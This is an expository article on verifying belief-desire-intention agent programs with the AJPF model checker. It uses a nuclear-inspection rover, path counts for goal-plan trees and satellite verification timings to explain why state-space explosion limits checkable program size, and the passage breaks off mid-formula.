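# State-space explosion and the size limits of verifiable agent programs

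## BDI programs and how a model checker examines them

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) program controls an autonomous agent. It states the agent's beliefs, goals and plans explicitly and chooses each step by matching them against one another. Engineers have written such programs to make the high-level choices of satellites, search robots and inspection rovers. Because the beliefs, goals and plans are separate and readable in the code, another program, called a model checker, can work through every choice the agent could make and test whether a required property holds in all of them. However, the number of situations to examine grows exponentially with the size of the system, a problem that computer scientists call state-space explosion. This limits the size of the programs that anyone can check in practice. How large a checkable program can be, and whether keeping an agent within that limit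 makes it less capable, are separate questions that both depend on what exactly the checker does.

*Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020) traces later BDI languages to the Procedural Reasoning System, which Georgeff and Lansky introduced in 1987. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual definitions of beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are the agent's information about itself, other agents and its surroundings, and they may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. The terms come from psychology, but in a BDI program they refer to data structures. An agent believes something if it is in the agent's list of facts or follows from that list by the program's rules.

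### The rover's program

A short example shows all the parts. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated wheeled rover that inspects twelve waypoints in a nuclear waste store. The agent only chooses where to go next and when to take a reading, while other components handle steering, position and radiation sensing. Its program is in Gwendolen, a BDI language that Dennis and Farwer developed partly to test the link between BDI interpreters and a model checker (*Gwendolen*). The main plans follow, with explanations added after the double slashes.

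```
+!inspect(Location) :                  // trigger: a new goal, to inspect a place
  { ~B danger_red, ~B danger_orange,   // guard: no radiation warning,
    ~B going(0),                       //   not already heading for the entrance,
    B location_coordinate(Location, LocationName, X, Y, Z) }  // find the place
  <- +going(Location), move(X,Y,Z);    // body: note the destination, then drive

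+movebase_result(Id,3) :               // trigger: the last move succeeded
  { B going(L1), B next_location(L1, L2) }  // guard: find this stop and the next
  <- -going(L1), inspect,              // body: erase the note, take a reading,
  +inspected(L1), +!inspect(L2);       //   record it, adopt the next goal

+movebase_result(Id,3) :               // trigger: the last move succeeded
  { B going(0) }                       // guard: the stop was the entrance
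  <- print("Decontamination"), do_nothing;   // body: stay there

+movebase_result(Id,2) :               // trigger: the last move failed
  { B going(Location) }                // guard: there was a destination
  <- print("Failure");                 // body: log the failure

+danger_red :                          // trigger: a red radiation warning
  { ~B going(0), B location_coordinate(0,door,X,Y,Z) }  // guard: find the door
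  <- +going(0), move(X,Y,Z);           // body: note the entrance, drive there

+danger_orange :                       // trigger: an orange warning
  { ~B going(0), B location_coordinate(0,door,X,Y,Z) }  // guard: as for red
  <- +going(0), move(X,Y,Z);           // body: as for red
```

Every plan has a trigger, a guard in curly brackets and, after the arrow, a body of steps. A plus sign adds a belief, a minus sign removes one, and an exclamation mark marks the item as a goal. Capitalised names are variables, which the interpreter fills in by finding a matching belief. The tilde in `~B danger_red` means that the agent lacks the belief that there is red-level radiation. This is weaker than believing the place is safe, because an agent with no information would also pass the test.

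The agent starts with some of its beliefs, including the coordinates of every location and which location comes after each one. Location 0 is the entrance, where decontamination takes place. The program adds other beliefs to track what it is doing, such as `going(4)` while the rover drives to waypoint 4. The rest come from percepts, which are discrete pieces of information that reach the agent from its sensors or from other components. For radiation, a sensor component classes readings below 120 as green, those from 120 to just under 250 as orange, and those of 250 or more as red. The agent receives only the colour and reasons about that.

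### From percept to action

An interpreter runs the program by repeating a reasoning cycle. Suppose the rover has just arrived at waypoint 4. The navigation software reports success, which the agent receives as the percept `movebase_result` with the value 3. The interpreter adds this percept to the beliefs, and the addition counts as an event. The interpreter then collects the plans whose trigger fits the event. Three plans react to `movebase_result`, but one requires the value 2, so the other two remain.

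The interpreter then checks the guards. The agent believes `going(4)` and `next_location(4,5)`, so the first plan's guard succeeds and binds L1 to 4 and L2 to 5. The other plan's guard fails because the agent does not believe it is going to location 0. Only the first plan is therefore applicable. If several plans were applicable, the interpreter would by default choose the first on the list, though a language designer can replace that rule.

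Once selected, the plan becomes an intention. In *Model checking agent programming languages*, the paper that gives the fullest account of the machinery, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011) represent an intention as a stack of rows. Each row holds a step still to be done, the event that put it there, any condition on the step and the values of the variables. For the rover at waypoint 4 the stack looks like this, leaving out the column of conditions, where the top row carries the plan's guard and the other rows have nothing to test:

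| Event | Step | Variables |
|---|---|---|
| `+movebase_result(Id,3)` | `-going(4)` | L1 = 4, L2 = 5 |
| `+movebase_result(Id,3)` | `inspect` | L1 = 4, L2 = 5 |
| `+movebase_result(Id,3)` | `+inspected(4)` | L1 = 4, L2 = 5 |
| `+movebase_result(Id,3)` | `+!inspect(5)` | L1 = 4, L2 = 5 |

The interpreter works down from the top, erasing the old destination, sending the command to take a reading and recording waypoint 4 as inspected. The last row commits the agent to a new goal. This commitment is also an event, so the interpreter adds a row marked "no plan yet" to the stack. On a later pass, it matches that row with the program's first plan, checks for radiation warnings, looks up the coordinates of waypoint 5 and replaces the marker with two steps, which record the destination and send the rover there. If the reading at waypoint 4 has produced a red warning by then, the plan's guard fails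 and the rover does not set out for waypoint 5. The warning triggers its own plan, which sends the rover to the door.

BDI languages divide the reasoning cycle differently. *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* (2016) summarises the cycle of the Jason language as belief update, choice of an event, choice of a plan and choice of an intention, with at most one event and one action per cycle. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication in an Agent-Oriented Programming Language* (2011) distinguishes nine steps for AgentSpeak, the language on which Jason builds. Researchers are still changing the cycle. In the version set out in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026), the interpreter first drops goals that the agent has already achieved, and a new belief can trigger a reaction inside every current intention.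 These differences affect verification because the checker has to explore everything the cycle does, as well as what the programmer wrote.

### States, runs and properties

In model checking, a state records everything that can affect what happens next: the agent's beliefs, its intentions with their remaining steps, and the condition of the simulated environment. A transition leads from one state to a possible successor. For instance, when the rover takes its reading at waypoint 4, one transition leads to a state with a red warning and another to a state without one. A run is a path through these transitions from the initial state. It may be infinite, but model checking assumes that it passes through only finitely many different states.

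Model checking covers all of a program's runs, whereas testing tries only some. It checks each run against a property, which is a statement in formal logic about how runs must proceed. If a run breaks the property, the checker reports that run as a counterexample, and the programmer can follow it step by step to see how the fault occurs.

The logic is linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". "Always" (□) requires a condition to hold now and at every later moment of the run. "Eventually" (◇) requires it to hold now or at some later moment. Each is a special case of a more general operator. "φ until ψ" requires ψ to come true at some point and φ to hold at every moment before that. "Eventually ψ" is the case where φ is trivially true. "φ releases ψ" requires ψ to hold up to and including the moment when φ comes true, or forever if φ never does. "Always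 ψ" is the case where φ is false throughout.

Temporal operators by themselves cannot refer to what an agent believes or wants. AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), the checker behind most of the published results on Gwendolen programs, therefore supplies five more:

| Operator | Holds when | Rover example |
|---|---|---|
| B (belief) | the statement follows from the agent's beliefs | B(jackal, going(0)) |
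| G (goal) | the statement is among the agent's goals | G(jackal, inspect(5)) |
| I (intention) | it is a goal and the agent has selected a plan for it | I(jackal, inspect(5)) |
| A (action) | the last action to change the environment was this one, by this agent | A(jackal, inspect) |
| P (percept) | the statement is a percept that is true in the environment | P(danger_red) |

Jackal is the make of the rover and serves as the agent's name. Property files use the letter D for actions, as do Luckcuck and colleagues in their formulas, and the current version also has an operator for the intention to perform a particular action. One of the properties that they checked for the rover reads, in the notation of a property file:

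```
[] ( B(jackal, danger_red) -> <> B(jackal, going(0)) )
```

In words, the property is that whenever the rover believes there is red-level radiation, it eventually believes that it is going to location 0, the entrance. The property concerns only this second belief, a bookkeeping belief that the program adds just before the `move` command, and does not cover the command itself or the rover's arrival.

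A program can satisfy a formula without doing what the formula was meant to require. The rover's program was supposed to inspect each waypoint it reached, and the first formula required an `inspect` action to eventually follow arrival at waypoint *i*. But the action does not name a waypoint, so a program that skipped waypoint 4 and inspected waypoint 5 would still have satisfied the formula for waypoint 4. The researchers therefore also checked a second version, which relies on the belief that the program records after each inspection.

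The language has other limits. It has no "for all", so a requirement about every waypoint must be written as a separate property for each one. It handles decimal numbers poorly, so the rover's properties use waypoints instead of coordinates. It also cannot express one agent's beliefs about another agent's beliefs.

### Running a program every way it can go

AJPF accesses the agent's states through layers of Java software. The Gwendolen program is the top layer. A parser translates it into objects from the Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL), a toolkit of Java classes for beliefs, plans, intentions and the stages of a reasoning cycle, which developers use to build interpreters for BDI languages. The interpreter runs on Java PathFinder, a model checker for Java programs from NASA. An ordinary Java virtual machine executes a program once, but PathFinder's virtual machine saves the state wherever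 execution could continue in more than one way, follows one continuation as far as it goes, then returns to the saved state and takes the next.

A controller sits between the interpreter and PathFinder. It lets an agent complete one reasoning cycle, tests the property and then lets the next cycle begin. Branching comes mainly from the scheduler, which picks the next agent to move when there are several, and from the simulated environment, which can supply different percepts at the same point. With a single agent such as the rover, the branches come from the environment.

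*The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024* (Dennis, 2024) prints the record of such a search for two agents, one holding a block and the other a flag. From state 5 the checker tries state 6, returns to 5, tries state 7, and then backtracks to state 4, where it finds a path to a new state, 8. One of the continuations from 8 leads to state 6, which the checker has already recorded, so it backtracks without exploring that state again. Without this state matching, it would repeat the same work whenever two paths led to the same state.

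According to *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024), the first substantial work on checking BDI programs translated a variant of AgentSpeak into Promela, the input language of the general-purpose checker SPIN, which then examined the translation. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, stress that AJPF has the advantage of examining the code the agent will run in operation, and that it does so beforehand, so the robot loses no speed. This approach also makes AJPF dependent on the software beneath it. The 2024 release still needs Java 8 because the version of PathFinder that comes with it does not work with anything later.

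### Searching for a violation

"Sooner or later" is a claim about a whole run, so no single state can confirm or refute it. AJPF instead negates the property and searches for a run that satisfies the negation. For the rover, the negation is that at some moment the agent believes there is red-level radiation, and from that moment on it never believes that it is going to the entrance.

AJPF converts the negated property into a Büchi automaton, an abstract machine that follows a run state by state and accepts an infinite run if it passes through a marked condition infinitely often. The automaton for the rover's property needs only two conditions. It starts in "waiting", which places no restrictions on the run. Whenever the agent believes `danger_red` and does not believe `going(0)`, the automaton may move to "violating", the marked condition, and it may stay there only while the agent still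 does not believe `going(0)`.

The checker then searches a combined graph, the product automaton. Each node pairs a state of the program with a condition of the property's automaton, and an edge joins two nodes only if both the program and the property's automaton can take that step. A path that can stay in "violating" forever is a counterexample. The rover's program has no such path. The red warning triggers a plan that adds `going(0)`, after which the property's automaton has no transition it can take from "violating", so the branch ends.

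If the program's last plan, the one for orange warnings, were deleted, the program could violate the corresponding property for orange. After an orange reading the agent would still adopt the goal to inspect the next waypoint, but the guard of the first plan would block it for as long as the warning lasted, and nothing else would send the rover to the door. In a run where the warning never cleared, the automaton would stay in "violating" indefinitely, and AJPF would report that run.

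The manual includes an example of such a report. Dennis asks AJPF to prove the false claim that the second of the two agents, which starts with the flag, will eventually believe it is holding the block. Apart from its start, the automaton for the negated claim has one condition, numbered 2, in which the agent does not believe it is holding the block. AJPF prints the path that violates the claim as a list of pairs, each joining one of program states 0 to 6 to condition 2. The log shows that the second agent puts down its flag, performs an action with a random outcome and goes to sleep. The first agent then puts down the block, which wakes the second, but the second goes back to sleep without picking the block up.

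AJPF builds the product graph as the program runs, rather than constructing all of it before checking. According to *Model Checking AORTA* (2015), this makes verification more efficient. AJPF can therefore report a violation after exploring a fraction of the states. To confirm that a property holds, however, it must rule out a violation on every branch.

### What "no errors detected" establishes

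When the search finds no violation, AJPF prints "no errors detected". This means that every run of this program, under this interpreter and this model of the environment, satisfies this property at the moments when AJPF tests it.

By default, AJPF runs its tests at the end of each reasoning cycle. A user can tell it to record only the states where the search could branch, but it may then miss an intention that forms and disappears between two tests.

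The interpreter is a Java program, and AJPF can run without a proof that the interpreter is correct. Dennis and Fisher reported in 2008 that they had implemented another BDI language, GOAL, with the AIL toolkit. Dennis and colleagues used that implementation as an example in 2011. They had not proved that it matched the published definition of GOAL exactly, though they thought such a proof feasible. The lack of a proof matters less for a robot that runs on the same interpreter as the checker, because any peculiarity of the interpreter is then present in both.

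The environment matters most. PathFinder can explore only Java, so someone has to write a Java stand-in for the waste store, with its radiation readings and its reports of completed moves. If the stand-in never produces some combination of percepts that the real store could produce, the check does not cover that combination. Even if the stand-in produces every combination, the check supports conclusions only about the agent's choices. Dennis and colleagues (2018) make this explicit by replacing the requirement that nothing bad ever happens with the requirement that the agent never believes that something bad is happening. They describe the resulting guarantees as covering the system's decisions, not its external effects.

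The rover's agent takes a success report from the navigation software to mean that the rover has reached a waypoint, but in simulated trials the rover stopped on average about 21 centimetres from its target. A radiation sensor that wrongly reported green in a dangerous spot would do more harm, because the agent would never acquire the belief `danger_red`. The property about returning to the entrance would remain true, but the rover would carry on to the next waypoint.

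## Why the number of states grows so quickly

The time AJPF needs to confirm a property depends on the number of nodes in the product automaton. A longer property can add conditions to the property's automaton. The program gains states when the environment can supply more combinations of percepts, when an agent pursues several intentions at once, and when several agents run side by side.

### The bound on checking time

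The standard bound for linear temporal logic appears in a tutorial by Vardi, *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic*. Let |P| be the size of the program's state graph and |φ| the length of the formula. A checker can then decide whether the program satisfies the formula in time

```
O( |P| × 2^O(|φ|) )
```

where O means "up to a constant factor". The time is proportional to the number of program states and exponential in the length of the formula. Both parts come from the product automaton. The automaton for the negated formula has at most 2^O(|φ|) conditions, each of which can pair with any program state, and the search for a violation takes time proportional to the size of the resulting graph. *Being correct is not enough* (2021) describes this bound as classical and tight.

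The exponential part is often harmless. The rover's property about red warnings needed an automaton with only two conditions. Vardi reports the usual view, dating back to Lichtenstein and Pnueli, that the bound is reasonable because specifications tend to be short.

A longer formula can still take a lot of computation to check. Suppose a single property required the rover to return to the entrance at some point in every run in which it inspected all twelve waypoints. The automaton for the negation would accept runs with twelve inspections and no return. It would have to track which waypoints the rover had already inspected, in any order, which takes 2¹² = 4,096 conditions. Twelve separate properties, one for each waypoint, avoid this multiplication but require twelve searches. According to *Model Checking of vGOAL*, AJPF explores the whole state space again for each property.

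The size of the program's state graph is usually the greater difficulty. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (Gaudel, Lassaigne and colleagues, 2013) points out that the number of states is exponential in the number of yes-or-no variables. A program may reach far fewer states than this upper limit. The rover's program adds a belief for each waypoint it inspects, and twelve beliefs that can each be present or absent have 4,096 combinations. But the rover follows a fixed route, so at most thirteen of those combinations can occur, from none inspected to all twelve. A program that let the rover choose its own route could reach all 4,096.

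The bound on time also assumes that the checker has enough memory. *Control Explicit—Data Symbolic Model Checking* (2013) stresses that the standard procedure works only if the checker stores the states of the product and detects duplicates. Vardi's theorem includes an alternative that needs very little space, on the order of (|φ| + log |P|)², but does not guarantee the same speed for it. In practice, a search can therefore fail by running out of memory as well as by taking too long.

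### Percepts and what the program remembers

Suppose an agent has ten independent yes-or-no percepts, and the environment can change any of them after each action. After each action, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of percepts. Over five actions, there are 1,024⁵ = 2⁵⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, possible input sequences. Testing them all at a million sequences a second would take about 36 years.

A model checker with state matching may have much less to explore, because many sequences can lead to the same state. If the program reacts only to the current percepts and keeps no record of earlier ones, its future depends on which of the 1,024 sets is present. The checker then stores 1,024 states, leaving aside the agent's position in its plans. Each state has 1,024 possible successors, so the search crosses about a million transitions, still a tiny fraction of the number of sequences.

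The reduction gets smaller as the program records more about its percepts. The table shows how many different states the five actions can lead to for each choice of what to record.

| What the program records | Possibilities per percept | States after five actions |
|---|---|---|
| The current value | 2 | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 |
| The current value, and whether the percept has ever been true | 3 | 3¹⁰ = 59,049 |
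| The current value, and how many times the percept has been true | 10 | 10¹⁰ = 10 billion |
| Every value, in order | 32 | 2⁵⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |

Each input sequence leads to its own state only in the last row. The environment is the same in all four rows, so the number of percepts alone does not determine the size of the state space.

Percepts that are not independent can have fewer combinations. The rover has separate percepts for orange and red warnings, but both come from one reading, which cannot be orange and red at once. If the simulated environment excludes that case, the two percepts have three combinations instead of four.

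### Intentions and agents that run side by side

An agent can have several intentions in progress and switch between them after any step. Two sequences of *l* steps each can be interleaved in (2*l*)! / (*l*! × *l*!) ways (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014, *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*). Two intentions of four steps each can interleave in 70 ways, and two of ten steps each in 184,756 ways.

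The number of states also grows more slowly if the order of the steps does not affect the agent's beliefs or surroundings, because a state then only has to record how far each intention has progressed. Two intentions of ten steps each have 11 × 11 = 121 combinations of positions. But each further intention of that length multiplies the total by eleven, so five intentions have 161,051 combinations.

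The interpreter partly determines how many of these combinations a checker encounters. If the interpreter chooses the next intention by a fixed rule, the checker does not branch on that choice. Different combinations can still arise from the timing of percepts, because a warning may start a second intention while the first is at any of its steps.

The same arithmetic applies to systems with several agents. Dennis and colleagues, who verified programs for satellites and other systems, define the state of a multi-agent system as an ordered list (tuple) of the local states of all the agents and the state of the environment, so the numbers of possible values for each entry multiply. *Formal System Modeling*, a set of lecture slides by Tripakis (2019), gives the example of ten asynchronous processes with ten states each, which have 10¹⁰ states in total. Doubling the number of states per process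 raises the total to about 10¹³, whereas doubling the number of processes raises it to 10²⁰. Adding a second agent can therefore enlarge the state space far more than moderately extending the first.

Processes that wait for one another reach fewer combinations than this. AJPF's scheduler also chooses only among agents that are awake, according to *Model Checking AORTA*, so a sleeping agent adds no branches until something wakes it.

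Demri, Laroussinie and Schnoebelen, in *A Parametric Analysis of the State Explosion Problem in Model Checking*, describe state explosion as the problem that arises in verifying a system given as a synchronised product of smaller ones. Each new component adds to the program text but multiplies the state space. The phrase "linear in the size of the program" can therefore mislead. Godefroid and Wolper, in *A Partial Approach to Model Checking*, note that it is correct only if "size" means the size of the product of all the processes.

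Godefroid and Wolper object to the way checkers usually treat concurrency, and call it "unarguably silly" to explore every order of independent events. *n* independent events can occur in *n*! orders, so ten events have 3,628,800. Even a checker that merges identical states still has to visit 1,024 states for ten events, one for each set of events that may have occurred so far, although a single order would often be enough to test the property. In a standard exercise with five processes that compete for shared resources, the full graph has 2,163 states, and a graph that leaves out redundant orders has 72.

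### Counting the paths through a BDI program

A BDI agent can try a different plan when one fails, which also multiplies the program's possible behaviours. Winikoff and Cranefield measured this effect by counting the paths through such programs, to find out how many tests it would take to try every path.

They represent a program as a goal-plan tree. The plans that could achieve a goal are placed below it, and each plan's sub-goals are placed below that plan. The agent needs only one of a goal's plans to succeed, but a plan succeeds only if all of its sub-goals and actions do. In one of their examples, an agent with the goal of getting home can take the train, cycle or catch the bus. If it walks to the station and finds the trains delayed, that plan fails and the agent tries another.

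To obtain formulas, they assume a uniform tree in which every goal has *j* applicable plans and every plan above the lowest level has *k* sub-goals. There are *ℓ* actions before, between and after the sub-goals, and each action can succeed or fail. A plan at the lowest level has *ℓ* actions and no sub-goals. The depth *d* is the number of layers of goals. Let S be the number of successful paths and F the number of failed ones. If the agent gives up as soon as a plan fails, the counts are:

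```
S(goal, d) = j × S(plan, d-1)
F(goal, d) = j × F(plan, d-1)

S(plan, 0) = 1
F(plan, 0) = ℓ

S(plan, d) = s^k                     where s = S(goal, d)
F(plan, d) = ℓ + (F(goal, d) + ℓ × s) × (1 + s + ... + s^(k-1))
```

A goal's count is a sum over its plans, because the agent picks one of them. The number of successful paths through a plan is a product, because each way of achieving one sub-goal can combine with each way of achieving the next. The last line adds up the places where a plan can fail after all its earlier steps have succeeded.

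If the agent tries the remaining plans after a failure, only the two lines for goals change:

```
S(goal, d) = sum for i = 1 to j of
             F(plan, d-1)^(i-1) × S(plan, d-1) × j!/(j-i)!
F(goal, d) = j! × F(plan, d-1)^j
```

Here *i* is the number of plans the agent tries. The first *i* − 1 fail and the last succeeds. The factorials count the orders in which the agent could try the plans. The goal fails only if all *j* plans fail.

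With two plans per goal, two sub-goals per plan and one action in each position, the formulas give these results:

| Layers of goals | Successful, no retry | Failed, no retry | Successful, with retry | Failed, with retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 26 | 1,024 | 1,922 |
| 3 | 128 | 614 | 6,332,669,231,104 | about 1.82 × 10¹³ |

The tree in the last row has only 21 goals, 42 plans and 62 actions, and an execution without failures takes 13 actions.

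Retrying has such a large effect because a failed attempt no longer ends the path, and the agent can follow each way of failing with an attempt at the other plan. In the last row, each plan for the top goal can fail in 3,019,651 ways, and the agent can then complete the other plan in 1,048,576 ways. The product of these numbers, doubled because either plan can come first, accounts for nearly all of the 6.3 trillion successful paths. Each plan's counts are already high because the same multiplication happens in the layers below.

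Designers include this retry mechanism because it makes agents much more reliable. Winikoff and Cranefield calculated the chance of failure for a tree with three plans per goal, three sub-goals per plan and four layers of goals, in which each action has a 5% chance of failing. The top goal fails 98% of the time without retrying and 0.86% with it.

Winikoff and Cranefield acknowledge that the uniform tree is unrealistic. It treats every plan as applicable, whereas the guards in a real program rule many out. However, the formulas also leave out goals that fail for lack of an applicable plan and any interleaving of sub-goals, both of which would raise the counts. Winikoff and Cranefield programmed two very small trees in JACK, a commercial BDI platform, and obtained exactly the 6 and 162 paths that their model predicted.

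A workflow system from the car maker Daimler has 57 goals in its published diagram. By the same method, it has 294,912 successful paths without retrying, and between about 10¹² and 3 × 10²⁰ with retrying, depending on whether each plan contains one action or four. These numbers are smaller than one might expect from a uniform tree of similar size, but still far too large for anyone to test every path.

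Not every BDI program retries in this way. In Jason, for example, a failure produces an event, and the programmer decides how the agent responds. The rover's program only logs a failed move and does not try another plan.

### Conventional programs and weaker tests

Conventional programs can also have many paths, so Winikoff and Cranefield made the same calculation for conventional programs without loops, built from single statements, sequences and two-way choices. If the number of statements *m* is a multiple of three and at least six, such a program has at most 3^(*m*/3) paths. With 62 statements the maximum is 6,973,568,802. The BDI program with 62 actions has about 3,500 times as many paths, counting both successes and failures. The gap is usually even larger, because few conventional programs come near the maximum. Of the 8,448 possible programs with seven statements, only 32 have the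 maximum of 12 paths, and the average is 4.4.

Covering all paths is very demanding, however, so testers more often aim to cover all edges, which means running every branch in at least one test but not every combination of branches. In *How Testable are BDI Agents?*, Winikoff (2016) calculated how many tests this would take for the four trees in the earlier paper. In *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, Winikoff (2017) published higher figures for the same trees and added conventional programs that can handle exceptions (errors that interrupt normal execution). The last column below gives the largest number of tests that such a program of equal size could need if 1% of its statements are exception handlers, a share in line with surveys of real code.

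| Actions in the tree | Successful paths, with retry | Tests to cover all edges (2016) | Tests to cover all edges (2017) | Conventional program with exceptions (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 6.33 × 10¹² | 78 | 141 | 122 |
| 363 | 1.02 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 2,961 | 6,391 | 1,801 |
| 776 | 1.82 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 808 | 1,585 | 6,940 |
| 627 | 3.13 × 10¹⁸⁴ | 4,767 | 10,777 | 4,362 |

Automated testing can handle even the higher figures. They also weaken the claim that BDI programs are harder to test. The BDI program needs more tests in three of the four cases, but for the tree with 776 actions the conventional program can need over four times as many. Switching off retrying removes almost all of the paths but barely changes the number of tests needed to cover all edges.

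Winikoff regards edge coverage as a minimum standard. An agent's earlier actions change its environment, so a plan that works at the start of a run may not work after another plan has failed halfway. Tests can cover every edge and still miss the combination that causes a fault.

### What a count of paths means for a model checker

Unlike a tester, a model checker that merges identical states does not have to follow every path from beginning to end. Merging loses nothing, because if two paths arrive at the same state, everything that could follow one could also follow the other. The property's automaton keeps track of whatever information about the past is needed to check the property.

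The tree with 62 actions has far fewer states than paths. Suppose the state records only which action comes next and, for each goal in progress, whether the other plan has already failed. Three goals are in progress for 32 of the actions, two for 24, and one for 6. The number of states is therefore 32 × 8 + 24 × 4 + 6 × 2 = 364, plus one for final success and one for final failure. All 24.6 trillion paths run through these 366 states. The same method gives 17,330 states for the tree with 363 actions, which has more than 10¹⁰⁷ paths.

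Failure handling also increases the number of states far less than the number of paths. Without retrying, the smaller tree has 742 paths and 64 states. Retrying multiplies the paths by about 33 billion and the states by less than six.

These state counts are close to the minimum, because they assume that actions leave no other trace. Real actions change the environment, and real agents record what they have done. If the program kept a complete log of its actions and their results among its beliefs, two paths that had split would never reach the same state again, and there would be at least as many states as paths. A program with many paths can therefore have a few hundred states or many trillions, but a program with only a few paths, all of them short, cannot have many states.

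Winikoff and Cranefield considered model checking a promising alternative to testing, partly because it does not have to check cases one at a time. But in 2014 they judged that it could still handle only quite small agent systems, and they noted that one earlier study of BDI programs had left out failure handling.

Merging also requires states to match exactly, so a detail that has no effect on the agent's decisions can prevent it. For example, the rover's percept `movebase_result(Id,3)` includes an identifier for the move, which none of the rover's plans uses to decide anything. But if the simulated environment gave every move a new number and the agent kept the old percepts among its beliefs, the checker would treat each return to an otherwise identical situation as a new state.

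## The programs that were verified, their sizes and the time taken

Few studies of BDI programs report both how many states the checker explored and how long it took. The most detailed figures come from Dennis and colleagues, who ran AJPF on a program for controlling satellites. Their preprint first appeared in 2013, and they measured the times on a dual-core 2.8 GHz MacBook with 8 GB of memory.

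### A satellite and its leader

The satellites fly in low Earth orbit, where each is in view of a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass, so they have to get into formation and handle faults largely on their own. Each satellite has thrusters along the x, y and z axes. Each thruster has two fuel lines, so the satellite can switch to the other if one bursts.

In the published listing, the satellite's program has 21 plans and one belief rule, which derives a belief from other beliefs. The agent receives its position in the formation from a leader, requests a route calculation from another component, follows the route and then holds the position. If a thruster breaks, the agent switches to the second fuel line. If the thruster was already using that line, the agent aborts the manoeuvre and notifies the leader. The leader's program has 11 plans and seven belief rules in a simplified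 listing. Both listings omit some routine code, so the complete programs are somewhat larger.

Dennis and colleagues had not written this code with verification in mind. To check it, they replaced the rest of the satellite with Java code that could supply any combination of a chosen set of percepts and messages after each action. The table lists their eleven checks. "Inputs" is the number of percepts or messages that could each be present or absent, and the last column gives the number of states per second.

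| Agent and property | Inputs | States | Time | States per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite: holds its position, if routes arrive and work | 2 | 33 | 10 s | 3.3 |
| Satellite: reaches its position or never has a route, if routes work | 2 | 33 | 10 s | 3.3 |
| Satellite: holds its position or believes a thruster is broken, if routes arrive | 8 | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s | 3.5 |
| Satellite: holds its position although thruster x can fail, if repairs work | 4 | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s | 6.6 |
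| Satellite in a team: tells the leader that it is holding its position | 4 | 472 | 3 min 34 s | 2.2 |
| Satellite in a team: sends that message only if it believes it | 4 | 472 | 3 min 15 s | 2.4 |
| Leader: believes a line has formed, if all satellites reply | 4 | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s | 1.3 |
| Leader: never gives one satellite two positions | 4 | 1,563 | 10 min 53 s | 2.4 |
| Leader: never gives two satellites the same position | 4 | 1,563 | 10 min 53 s | 2.4 |
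| Leader, changing formations: believes a square has formed | 4 | 1,892 | 29 min 58 s | 1.1 |
| Leader, changing formations: after the square, believes a line has formed | 4 | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s | 0.85 |

The printed formula about giving one satellite two positions is weaker than its description. It requires that if the leader believes it has put satellite 1 on the left, it does not also believe it has put that satellite both in the middle and on the right. A leader that assigned satellite 1 to only the left and the middle would satisfy the formula.

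Allowing thrusters to fail greatly increased the number of states. AJPF found 33 states when no thruster could fail and the environment had two inputs, and 16,609 when all three could fail, which raised the number of inputs to eight. Eight inputs have 64 times as many combinations as two, but the number of states grew by a factor of about 500. One likely reason is that the agent also stores whether it has repaired a thruster or aborted, so the same inputs can occur with many different agent states.

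On average, each of the six extra inputs multiplied the number of states by about 2.8, although the two checks also tested different properties. If that growth continued, a checker a hundred times as fast could handle only four more inputs in the same time. The researchers had already limited the inputs. For example, they let the satellite receive reports about only the middle position in the formation, although the program has names for eight positions.

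### Why time does not follow the number of states

AJPF took nearly as long to check 3,333 states of the leader as 16,609 states of the satellite. Dennis and colleagues explain that some states take much more work to generate than others. The interpreter evaluates guards and belief rules on the way to each new state, and it slows down considerably when these require a lot of logical inference.

The leader's rules show what this involves. Two of them determine whether a formation is complete:

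```
B in_formation(F) :-               // formation F is complete if
  ~(B pos(F, P),                   //   it has no position P
    ~(B agent_at(P)));             //   without a satellite in it

B agent_at(Pos) :-                 // a position has a satellite in it if
  B position(Ag, Pos),             //   the leader assigned one to it
  B maintaining(Ag);               //   and that satellite is holding it
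```

The interpreter evaluates the upper rule by applying the lower rule to each position in the formation in turn, which may mean trying several satellites. The satellite's only belief rule just looks up which fuel line a thruster is using.

Changing formations adds work for the interpreter. The leader aims for a line only after the square is complete, so the interpreter must evaluate `in_formation(square)` to determine which formation the leader should aim for. The two checks with changing formations were also the slowest, at 1.1 and 0.85 states per second.

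Verification time also depends on the property being checked. In three checks of the leader's program with the same formation and inputs, AJPF took 18 minutes for 1,381 states in one check and 11 minutes for 1,563 states in each of the other two. The formula in the slower check is longer because it assumes that each of four satellites will reply. AJPF has to translate this formula into an automaton, and the time this takes is not reflected in the number of states.

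A long property can also raise the rate. The states in the table are nodes of the product automaton, so one program state can be counted several times. If the checker can reuse the program state, the extra nodes take little time. This may be why one of the longest properties has the highest rate, 6.6 states per second.

Together, the eleven checks covered 30,241 states in 3 hours and 48 minutes, an average of 2.2 states per second. At the rates in the table, a program with a million states would take between 42 hours and two weeks to verify.

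### A property with too many assumptions

Dennis and colleagues wanted to show that the satellite would hold its position even if its thrusters broke, provided that repairs worked. For thruster x, they expressed "repairs work" as two assumptions, which read as follows in the notation of a property file, slightly simplified:

```
[] ( A(ag1, change_line(x)) -> <> ~B(ag1, broken(x)) )
[] ( B(ag1, broken(x)) -> [] ~B(ag1, aborted(thruster_failure)) )
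```

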